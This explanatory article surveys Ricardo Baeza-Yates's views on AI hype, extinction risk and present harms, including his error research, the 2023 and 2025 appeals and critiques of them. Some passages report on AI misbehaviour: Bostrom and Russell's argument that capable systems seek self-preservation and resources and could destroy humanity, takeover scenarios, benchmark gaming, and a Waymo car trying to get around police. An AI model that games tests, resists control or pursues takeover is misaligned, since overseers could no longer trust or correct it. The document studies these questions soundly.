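# Ricardo Baeza-Yates on AI hype and extinction risk

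## Baeza-Yates and his record on AI hype and extinction warnings

Ricardo Baeza-Yates (born 1961) is a Chilean computer scientist who has worked on text search, web search engines, algorithmic bias and, more recently, the harm that software does to people. He argues that companies and some researchers oversell what artificial intelligence can do, that people should not describe machines in human terms, and that the damage AI already causes deserves more attention than predictions of superintelligent machines or human extinction. Many leading AI researchers take extinction more seriously, and since 2023 a good number of them have signed public appeals about it. His own remarks on extinction are short and appear in an article, a few interviews and some lecture slides that are mostly about other things.

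### From text search to responsible AI

Baeza-Yates studied electrical engineering and computing at the Universidad de Chile and took his doctorate at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989, with a thesis on efficient text searching. His best-known result from that period is the shift-or algorithm, which finds a word in a text by storing the state of the search as a row of bits, one for each letter of the word. For each new character of the text, the computer shifts the row by one place and combines it with a stored pattern for that character. A zero in the last position means the whole word has just matched. The work per character doesn't depend on the word's length, as long as the row fits into a single unit of the processor's memory. He later co-wrote *Modern Information Retrieval* (1999), a widely used textbook on search.

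From 2006 to 2016 he worked for Yahoo, where he founded and led the research labs in Barcelona and Santiago and became a vice-president of research. He then spent four years as chief technology officer of NTENT, a search company. From January 2021 to March 2025 he was director of research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, on its Silicon Valley campus.

In *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, a 2025 interview, Baeza-Yates told his former doctoral student Graells-Garrido that search engines led him to study bias. People choose the first results more often because they come first, so an engine that learns from clicks can overestimate the quality of pages it already ranks highly. He then studied differences between groups of users, such as what men and women search for.

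In October 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, published its Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems, with Baeza-Yates as one of the two main authors. The nine principles include minimizing harm, transparency, accountability, and limiting environmental impact. He says he pushed for the first, "legitimacy and competency", which he takes to mean that a team should analyse a system's effect on human rights, and show that it is competent to build the system, before anyone uses it. The principles apply to algorithms in general, which fits his view, repeated since then, that the law should deal with harm regardless of the technology that caused it.

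Baeza-Yates uses the term "responsible AI" for building and using AI so that identifiable people and institutions answer for its effects. In his July 2026 lecture slides, *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, he rejected "ethical AI" because ethics is a human trait, and "trustworthy AI" because it implies that users should trust something that does not always work.

His current posts are less certain. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a profile from the digital humanism programme at Vienna's technical university, lists him as Search Chief Scientist at You.com, a San Francisco company, with part-time chairs at KTH in Stockholm, Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and the Universidad de Chile. The July 2026 slides also list the You.com post, but in September 2026 the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio called him chief scientific officer of Theodora AI. He may hold both jobs or have moved between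 them. Graells-Garrido wrote in 2025 that Baeza-Yates would become the first director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's AI institute that September, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a short biography, lists him in that job. His 2026 biographies omit it, so he had probably left by then.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

Three terms recur in the public argument about extinction. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks.

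The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organized the first appeal, the pause letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

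The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, that it was not asking anyone to halt all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell headed the institute's list of prominent signatories.

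The signatories posed four questions and never used the word "extinction". They first asked whether to let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all jobs, including fulfilling ones. Baeza-Yates shares both concerns. They then asked about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilization. They also wanted watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

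The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause, law or agency. The Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared it. According to MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, hundreds of leading figures signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bill Gates also signed. The organizers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement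 Press Release*.

The Future of Life Institute returned with a stronger demand on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again, alongside Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Decoder pointed out in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the 2023 letter had done nothing to slow the industry.

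Baeza-Yates is not among the prominent signatories the organizers named for any of the three appeals. Those names are selected from much longer lists, so his absence is only weak evidence that he did not sign the extinction statement or the 2025 call. The evidence is stronger for the pause letter, because he criticized it in print within weeks.

### What he has said, by date

His doubts about AGI are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. On 24 August 2022, the Machine Ethics podcast released an interview with him, *Rights, trust and ethical choice with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Byford and Baeza-Yates, 2022). The host's summary of topics includes "questioning people's intent to create AGI", which shows that the two men discussed why anyone would want to build AGI but gives little indication of how Baeza-Yates answered.

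Baeza-Yates discussed the pause letter in *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?* ("Can we contain generative artificial intelligence?"), published in the first-half 2023 issue of Revista Bits de Ciencia, a magazine of the Universidad de Chile's computer science department. The article opens with ChatGPT's false report, in February 2023, that he had died in 2021. He wrote that the letter rested on "peligros futuros exagerados" (exaggerated future dangers), which he identified with "so-called" general intelligence. He credited the letter with "the virtue of attracting the public's attention", but wrote that it had several underlying ethical problems. He did not specify them. His footnote cites a statement by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a 2021 critique of large language models, but their objections are not necessarily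 his.

"Exaggerated future dangers" fairly describes about half the letter. The signatories' first question was about machine-made falsehood, which is also the main subject of Baeza-Yates's own article, subtitled "Or will it bring the end of digital truth?" Some of his remedies also match theirs. He wanted watermarks on generated content, extensive evaluation before release, and a rule that companies cannot use their terms of service to escape liability. They differed on what to regulate. He proposed no limit on training larger models and wanted his requirements to cover every application, with or without AI, while the signatories singled out the most powerful systems.

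The latest event he mentions in the article took place on 11 May 2023, nineteen days before the extinction statement came out. He is not known to have commented on that statement by name.

Baeza-Yates had an opportunity to respond to the extinction statement on 7 June 2023, eight days after its release, when he gave a public lecture on responsible AI at TU Wien in Vienna. In *Don’t Humanize AI!*, the university's account of the evening, Aichinger-Fankhauser (2023) reported his remarks on racial bias in a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, on attempts to read sexual or political orientation from faces, and on the resources AI consumes. He told the audience that keeping humans "in the loop" was not enough and that they should be in charge. She mentions neither of that spring's appeals, but a lecture summary leaves things out, so the omission is not evidence of how he reacted to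 them.

His most direct words about extermination come from an undated interview with 11Onze, a Catalan financial website. 11Onze's *The evolution of artificial intelligence* mentions ChatGPT and gives his Northeastern post, so it falls between late 2022 and March 2025, most likely in 2023. He thought it possible that the future would bring "a type of augmented humanity, rather than robots that dominate or exterminate us". People are always the ones in control, he added, and if they are not, "it is because of us, not because of artificial intelligence". The first remark is a hedged expectation with no probability attached. The second is mainly about blame. It leaves room for people to lose control through their own negligence, which is close to what the pause letter's signatories feared. (The prediction in the same article that AI will surpass human intelligence is the website's own.)

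In 2024 Baeza-Yates became the first computer scientist to win Chile's National Prize for Applied and Technological Sciences, and two Chilean interviews followed. He was still at Northeastern when he spoke to Martínez and Gutiérrez for *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*. Asked how he imagined the digital world in ten or twenty years, he said he preferred not to make predictions. He offered a utopia in which AI does the work nobody likes, a universal income supports everyone, and people follow their real passions. He said that, leaving discrimination aside, mental health and disinformation were perhaps the two most important negative effects. He also complained that ethics always lags behind technology because each company has to move faster than some rival. The pause letter's signatories had made much the same complaint about labs in an "out-of-control race", but they proposed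 a different remedy.

In the second interview, from 2025, Graells-Garrido asked whether AI was a bubble or a lasting change. Baeza-Yates answered that it was both, like the internet before 2000, and that nobody yet knew which part was which. He has been harsher about what language models can do. In the interview, he also warned of a "humanizing" bias, the tendency to attribute to models human qualities they lack.

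Baeza-Yates's July 2026 slides from Vienna are for a lecture he first gave in 2024 and has since updated. He lists ten kinds of irresponsible AI, including automated discrimination, pseudoscience, copyright problems, mental health and "cognitive loss", but not extinction. AGI appears as a label on a chart of risks, and one of the later slides is headed "Do Not Humanize Technology!"

By September 2026, Baeza-Yates was criticizing both ends of the debate. El Mercurio asked him about Bill Gates's new essay on the turbulent age of AI in an interview dated 3 September, which GDA, a Latin American newspaper alliance, republished as *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*. He said essays of this kind help to balance "the exaggerated marketing of the big technology companies" and "the dystopian predictions of some scientists in the field". He named no scientists,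 so it is unclear whether he meant predictions of extinction or other bleak forecasts. He found Gates's analysis useful even though Gates had signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

He also agreed with Gates that the world lacks coordinated action on AI. Gates wanted the countries that host the main developers to start agreeing on common rules immediately, before competition made it harder. Baeza-Yates called joining forces "the only way to have a better and fairer world". He gave an economic reason, saying that AI was making a few people rich while half the world's people could not use generative AI because they had no internet connection or did not speak a widely spoken language.

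## Why he thinks AI's abilities are overstated

Baeza-Yates makes his technical case most fully in "The Limitations of Data, ML & Us", the lecture that his July 2026 slides accompany. He first gave it at SIGMOD, a database research conference. ML stands for machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples. In the abstract, published in SIGMOD's *Keynote Talks* (2024), he promised a "deep dive" into supervised learning, where people have labelled each example with the right answer. Most of his evidence therefore comes from classifiers, such as programs that name the breed of a dog in a photograph. The lecture covers language models less, and some of his conclusions apply to them better than others.

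### Data as a stand-in for the world

He starts from the claim that data is a proxy for reality, a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. US courts, for example, use a tool called COMPAS to predict who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again, so a model trained on them learns to predict arrests. In the slides, Baeza-Yates compares COMPAS, which uses 137 features of a defendant and is right about 65% of the time, with a simple regression that uses two features and is right about 67% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other 135 features add no measurable accuracy, as one would expect if the weakness lay in the records and not in the method.

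More data doesn't always help either. He worked on a computer game that screens players for dyslexia, and it reached 81% accuracy with 4,000 Spanish speakers but 90% with only 1,500 English speakers. In his 2024 PyCon DE keynote to software developers, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*, he said this looks like an error until one asks a language expert. Spanish spelling follows pronunciation more closely than English spelling does, so the two versions of the game pose different problems.

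Baeza-Yates also argues that a model cannot learn what its data lacks. In his view, models can at best partly apply what they have learned to new cases, and "most data is in the future". He also thinks models learn different things from the same examples than people do. People filter and forget, and can recognize a cat after seeing one. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Su and colleagues made an image classifier change its answer by altering a single pixel, which a person would hardly notice.

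His claim that organizations usually have too little data and should "forget about Deep Learning" is now dated. Developers often start with a model already trained on an enormous general dataset, then adapt it with a few examples or describe the task to it. An organization's own data therefore matters less than it did when the organization had to train a model from scratch.

### Averages and gamed tests

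Baeza-Yates points out that a model with 83% accuracy could be perfect on simple cases and right only half the time on hard ones. This would happen if there were two simple cases for every hard one, since (100 + 100 + 50) / 3 is about 83. He and his co-author Abolfazl Mohammadi-Seif tested the effect of difficulty by training models to count the faces in pictures containing one to 18 faces. Errors rose as the pictures got more crowded, and models trained on simple pictures failed on crowded ones. A buyer who knows only a model's average accuracy therefore can't tell how well it will do on her own pictures.

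He is even more pessimistic about tests of language models, and called all current ones "completely anecdotal". In the 2024 keynote he compared them to taking one sample from the Atlantic and announcing that the ocean has no bacteria. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words.

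That is too strong, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Similarly, a thousand prompts drawn at random from real use would give a model's average success rate to within about three percentage points. The ocean comparison works better for rare failures. If a tester sees no failures in n random trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so a thousand clean trials can't rule out one disaster in every 400 uses.

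Test prompts are also rarely a random sample of real use. He pointed out to the developers that many companies pick tests that favour their own models. They can also train a model for the benchmark, which he calls "benchmaxing" and treats as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Apparent leaps in ability can come from how researchers score models, a point for which Baeza-Yates relies on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Many researchers at the time believed that as language models grew, they suddenly gained abilities that smaller models lacked altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the model gets each one right with probability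 p. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, while a score with partial credit climbs smoothly. The argument is about how suddenly abilities appear, and the abilities are still real, since a model that now gets 60% of the answers right could get almost none of them right before.

### Errors no person would make

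Even on a fair and representative test, accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the abstract of his 2024 lecture, *The Limitations of Data, Machine Learning and Us*, Baeza-Yates lists "evaluating success instead of harm" among the field's limitations. He has developed this part of his case the furthest. In 2022, he and Marina Estévez-Almenzar wrote about what they called non-human errors, which are mistakes a machine makes that no person would.

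Their example is a classifier that sorts photographs into 37 breeds, 12 of cats and 25 of dogs. It was right 3,071 times and wrong 241 times, an accuracy of about 93%. Most of the errors were understandable, since many breeds look alike. Eight of the errors, or 3%, were non-human errors, such as taking a cat for a dog. That is about one in 400 photographs.

The proportion can be far higher. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, tested ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, on 18,500 web pictures of the same 37 breeds. The network got 77% right, and 1,843 of its 4,280 errors (43%) crossed species, with 848 cats labelled as dogs and 995 dogs labelled as cats. A wrong breed picked at random would cross species about 45% of the time, so when the network got the breed wrong, it did little better than chance on the species. This is a surprisingly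 poor result for a network that gets three-quarters of the breeds right, and mislabelled or cluttered pictures may explain some of it. A network this old is also weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

He worries about such mistakes because he judges systems by the harm their errors do. Accuracy depends only on the total probability of a mistake, while expected harm is the sum of each type of mistake's probability multiplied by the harm it does. He told the developers that he wouldn't take an elevator that works 99% of the time, but he would take one that fails 1% of the time if it stops when it fails. He wants classifiers to have a similar safe stop and answer "I don't know" when their confidence is low. He also cites the Uber test car that in 2018 killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night with a bicycle. He said that any sober driver would have recognized her and that errors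 like this are dangerous partly because people aren't used to them.

In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) compared two automated systems with human annotators and also found important differences between their errors. According to Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's summary of that work, people tend to fail in poor light or at awkward angles, while the systems are more likely to mistake two different people for the same person.

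Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also tried to correct the worst errors. After the main classifier answers, a second model predicts whether the answer is wrong, and a third predicts whether the error is of the serious kind. If both predictions are yes, the system switches to the most probable answer in the opposite group, such as from dogs to cats. For skin lesions, the groups are benign and malignant, and the researchers report 34% fewer dangerous errors, a fall from 220 to 145. False alarms fell from 153 to 75, but missed cancers rose from 67 to 70. Baeza-Yates gives the detection of illness as a case where a miss can be worse than a false alarm, and by that standard the skin system got no safer. With prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115. The researchers also concede that people make some of these diagnostic errors, so "non-human" in this work has come closer to meaning "seriously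 harmful".

Harm also depends on how much people trust a system. Baeza-Yates told Graells-Garrido in 2025, crediting the linguist Emily Bender, that a search engine that is wrong 1% of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time. He argued that people will trust the first one completely and miss its errors, because very few experts know the right answer to a hard question. Whether he is right depends on how careful users of the inaccurate engine are. Over a hundred questions, someone who believes everything the accurate engine returns ends up with one false belief. The inaccurate engine returns fifty wrong answers, and its users end up with fewer false beliefs only if they reject all fifty. They might do that by giving up on the engine, but then they also lose its fifty right answers. The accurate engine can therefore do more harm, especially where one unnoticed error does great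 damage, as in medicine, but it usually won't.

### Words and predictions

Near the end of the July 2026 slides, Baeza-Yates lists human abilities that he says people wrongly attribute to AI. He writes that the machines do not see, read or write, because they do not understand anything. They do not reason or think, though they bluff convincingly and imitate people very well. They cannot lie, since they do not know what is true. They have no opinions, intentions or wish to manipulate anyone, though they reflect opinions, cause harm and spread misinformation. He also describes what people call hallucinations as mistakes.

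Some of Baeza-Yates's criticism is advice about which words to use for AI. A language model can answer questions about a page of text equally well whether or not anyone calls that "reading". He cares about the words because they affect who gets blamed. In *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, Baeza-Yates (2023) complained that when an automated credit check turns someone down, people blame the system and not the bank. He also uses human terms himself. In the same article he compared AI to a child learning right from wrong, and he admitted to Graells-Garrido that such terms are hard to avoid.

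Other items on the list imply predictions. If machines do not know what is true, they should be unreliable on specialized questions. In 2024 he said a chatbot's answer on a very specific topic would probably be "an invention or a mistake". If machines do not reason, they should fail at problems that take a long chain of correct steps. In the same keynote, he said language models would not become more intelligent until they had real knowledge, could reason and plan (he cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun), and understood context.

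He also writes that AI errors are "systematic by design", while human errors are noisy. Two tired judges may make different mistakes, but every copy of a deterministic program makes the same mistake on the same case. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they are noisy too, an exception he allowed for in 2024.

### The results of 2026

Several results that bear on these predictions came out after his July slides and September interview, and he is not known to have commented on them. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. The proof dates from 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that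 lets a computer check every step.

The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast algorithms can be. The first concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, it lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny (under 2% for a billion numbers, even if the new method had no overhead), but many other results in the field depended on these assumptions. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up (October 2026), an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.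 Baeza-Yates made his name in the same field, algorithm design.

The claim that machines "don't reason" has failed as a prediction about what they can do. A bluff does not pass a proof checker, and nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. If he replied that the models still do not "really" reason, he would only be making a claim about the word. His 2024 statement that models would need to reason and plan before they got much further has held up better, because one could argue that developers have since met that requirement. In July 2026, he still denied that machines reason at all.

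His claim about missing data still holds in a weaker form. The proof of the conjecture was not in the training data, but the definitions and techniques it needed probably were, and proving it required no new observations of the world. By contrast, a model cannot work out by reasoning alone that a road closed this morning. In mathematics, a model can also keep trying until the checker accepts its proof, but most real-life problems have no such checker.

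Waymo's driverless cars provide a test of the claims about errors on real roads. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). But on 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

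Baeza-Yates expected much of this. In 2024 he told the developers that they didn't need to convince him that automated cars would kill fewer people. He objected that the cars would also kill some people who would otherwise have lived. The freeway incidents fit his idea of a non-human error well. But if harm is what counts, as he insists, the 82% matters much more than how strange the failures are.

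His 2025 answer that AI is both a bubble and a lasting change fits these results better than his "do not humanize" list does. He also seems to consider AI more capable when he talks about work. In September 2026 he told El Mercurio, in the interview that GDA republished, that most of the jobs now disappearing are the easiest to get and the entry-level ones after university, so it will be hard for anyone to serve an apprenticeship. That worry assumes AI does a beginner's work reasonably well, or at least that employers believe it does.

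### Competence without understanding

People who take existential risk seriously can accept most of the list and still be worried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined superintelligence by what a system can do and left open whether it would be conscious. He argued that a very capable system could come into conflict with people whatever its goal, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), asks the reader to imagine a program that will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program does to beat its opponent. In his example, learning whether the program is conscious does not change the prediction.

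Their argument assumes that a system chooses actions by how well they serve an objective, that the objective leaves out something people care about, and that the system is competent enough that people can't easily stop it. It doesn't assume that machines understand anything in the sense Baeza-Yates denies. He himself grants that harm doesn't require a mind when he says that machines "have no intentions, but they can cause harm."

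Most of Baeza-Yates's examples of harm involve machines that fail at their task, like the Uber car that did not recognize a pedestrian, whereas Bostrom and Russell worry about machines that succeed at the wrong task. An ordinary malfunction ends once it has done its damage, but a system that pursues an objective may find another way to reach it when someone blocks the first. The Waymo car that tried to get around the patrol cars is a small, harmless example, which doesn't depend on the car having wanted to defy the police.

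His work on errors can support either side. Odd mistakes could ruin a long plan. For example, a system that makes one fatal mistake in every 400 steps has only about an 8% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. This is a decent reason to doubt that today's machines could outmanoeuvre people for long, though it weakens as systems get better at noticing and recovering from their mistakes. But he also calls non-human errors "unknown failure modes", and much of the worry on Russell's side is about failures that developers can't foresee, in systems that run as many identical copies.

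Baeza-Yates told the 2024 audience not to believe in existential threats, but he has been more careful in print. In the 2023 article he wrote that AI is unlikely, "in its current form, at least", to be plotting humanity's downfall. Russell could agree with that, since his argument doesn't assume that AI would plot against humanity, and it concerns systems more capable than those of 2023.

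## How he weighs extinction against present harms

In the July 2026 lecture, Baeza-Yates put AGI on the same chart as the everyday harms he usually discusses. The chart, titled "Risk: Frequency versus Impact", has eight labels: mental health, disinformation and unfair markets, discrimination, pseudoscience, incompetence, environmental impact, the work market and AGI. One scale runs from 0 to 1 and presumably shows frequency. The other has numbers from 1 to 5 billion, presumably people. He cites no sources on the slide for the placements, so the chart reflects his judgement more than measurement.

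If the unit is people, the numbers don't reach the 8 billion that extinction would kill. Such a scale also counts the people harmed but doesn't measure how badly each is hurt. Noriega and Casanovas, who have written on managing AI risk, treat these as separate quantities and assess risk by exposure, impact and likelihood.

He rarely includes AGI in his lists of harms. It is missing from the one in his February 2026 slides for a workshop in Washington (Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*). In June he co-organized Digital Futures' *Workshop on Responsible AI vs. AGI Hype* (2026) in Stockholm. The organizers wanted to counter AGI hype from industry and the media by discussing "real AI risks", among other things.

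### Harms that have already happened

In his abstract for the Stockholm workshop, Baeza-Yates wrote that his examples of pseudoscience and incompetence had harmed more than one million people. He uses two government programs as examples in his July slides.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of whom had to pay back years of support. Baeza-Yates puts the number of families at 26,000 and the share of immigrants at 42%. His timeline seems to merge this case with another. It includes a 2018 lawsuit by four NGOs and a February 2020 ruling that the system was unlawful, but that ruling was about SyRI, a separate system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag possible fraud.

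Australia's Robodebt scheme, which he dates to 2016–2020, was much simpler. The software took a welfare recipient's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year and hidden it while claiming. Baeza-Yates counts 470,000 wrong debts, which matches the number the Australian government agreed to refund in May 2020.

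He calls Robodebt an "AI loophole", because a law that covers only AI would not have applied to it. In an interview with Martínez and Gutiérrez, he gave a similar example, the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, Horizon, which he said had affected thousands of families. Both cases support his view that the law should deal with harm whatever technology causes it. They are weaker evidence about the dangers of AI, since a spreadsheet could have done what Robodebt did.

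His evidence on chatbots is newer and less certain. The July slides list two mass attacks (with the number 10, presumably the death toll), seven murders and 18 suicides, six of them by teenagers. The earliest case is a Belgian man who died after long conversations with a chatbot, as the press reported in March 2023. Baeza-Yates wrote in his 2023 article that the conversations lasted six months, but in the 2026 slides he gives six weeks.

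A list like this can't show how many of these people would have lived without the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would die by suicide in any year anyway. The list could also be far too short, because most conversations stay private. To measure the effect of chatbots on suicide, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them.

### Slower damage

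Baeza-Yates also worries about losses that no incident database would record. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that people took thousands of years to learn to find their way by the sun and stars, and lost the skill to GPS. He fears that other skills will follow. He chose generative AI's threats to higher education and mental health as the topic of an August 2026 lecture, according to TWAS's *Generative AI and its impact education and mental health* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs, offers some early support for the worry about skills. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the latest edition, initial findings suggest that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking.

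Cultural colonization, as he calls it, is a subtler harm. He says that a chatbot will answer seven when asked how many continents there are, because Americans count North and South America separately. Many Latin Americans learn that America is one continent. On harder questions, people may absorb another culture's answers without noticing and lose their own. He also thinks AI's harms fall on the wrong people. In the El Mercurio interview that GDA republished, he said that those who suffer from AI are generally the poorest.

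Harms like these are hard to place on a chart, since they may reach billions of people but hurt each one slightly and over decades. They may also matter for existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a distinction between decisive existential risks, which involve a single overwhelming event such as an AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed does permanent damage. Disinformation, which Baeza-Yates ranks among the worst present harms, could well contribute to an accumulative catastrophe.

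### Multiplying probability by harm

Baeza-Yates's expected-harm rule for classifiers gives a result that fits poorly with his priorities when it is applied to extinction. If AI had a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a figure invented for illustration, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, over 200,000 times the 35 on his chatbot list. The probability would have to fall to about one in 230 million for the two tolls to be equal.

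A count of people affected doesn't reflect this gap, because someone with a wrong debt and someone who dies each count as one. Nor does it show whether the damage can be repaired. Australia could refund its debts, but after extinction there would be nobody left to repair anything. The count also leaves out future generations, since the 8 million includes only people alive now. In *La adolescencia de la humanidad*, Rueda recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 argument that extinction would be an ethical disaster because the value of all future lives would be lost, though some philosophers deny that it is bad for people never to exist.

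The problem is the 0.1%, because no AI has ever wiped out a species and there is no past frequency to work from. A chance of one in a million gives 8,000 expected deaths and one in a billion gives eight, but nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. Even prominent estimates differ a good deal. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure for this century is 1 in 10, according to Diéguez (2026), and Geoffrey Hinton's is 20%, according to El Cronista's *El padrino de la inteligencia artificial lanzó una peligrosa predicción*.

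Diéguez scorns Ord's calculation and the fallback position that even a much smaller probability would demand attention because the stakes are so large. He has a point about the fallback, because with stakes this large, almost any imaginable disaster will dominate the calculation, and so will a tiny chance that a safety measure itself causes a catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds the political worry that a speculative probability of AGI becomes a fixed assumption and then constrains every other policy choice.

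*The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because nobody can rule out superintelligence soon, people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. A critic replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the probability for any single decade is very small. That reply might have worked if nothing were known about the present decade, but it is hard to defend after a year in which AI models proved famous conjectures. However, a 1% chance of superintelligence is still far from a 1% chance of extinction.

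Expected harm doesn't settle priorities either, because they should depend on how much an effort would reduce that harm. Cutting the invented 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but only if someone knows how to do it. Governments do know how to avoid another Robodebt. This seems to be the best defence of Baeza-Yates's priorities, and it doesn't require extinction to be impossible or even very unlikely.

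### His objection to the EU's risk categories

The EU's AI Act sorts AI applications by level of risk and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones. Baeza-Yates told Martínez and Gutiérrez that nobody yet knows how to measure that risk or the impact. He had criticised the levels themselves in a 2023 talk in Vienna, reported in Complexity Science Hub's *AI*. He said that risk is a continuous variable, so the four categories "do not really exist" and the boundaries are "completely arbitrary". He asked why there was a "high" and a "low" but no "medium", and compared the categories to race, which divides the continuous variable of skin colour.

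Arbitrary boundaries are a smaller problem than he suggests. Speed is continuous too, and speed limits are still useful. The Act also classifies many systems as high-risk based on their purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, so officials don't have to measure the risk of each one.

The complaint about measurement is more serious, but it also applies to his own chart. If nobody can measure the risk of a hiring program that companies already use, nobody can place AGI on a scale from 0 to 1. He could fairly reply that a lecture slide is a sketch and, unlike a law, binds no one, but then the slide can't show that AGI deserves less concern than the other seven items.

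Some people who worry about AGI also dislike the EU's approach. In *A(G)I and Risk*, Faroldi (2024) concluded that a risk-based framework is inadequate for AGI, mainly because AGI would mean a shift from products to agents. A regulator can classify a product by its purpose, but it is much harder to classify an agent that can take on almost any task and choose its own steps.

### The case for a low probability

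Baeza-Yates says too little about extinction to make much of an argument about its probability. In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the extinction statement with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which made a much fuller case that the probability is low. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then examine how species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment.

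They argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably know this and try to keep people alive. That could change once machines had taken over mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, but this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. To kill large numbers of people directly, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it. People also decide how many data centres to build, and so how much AI affects the climate.

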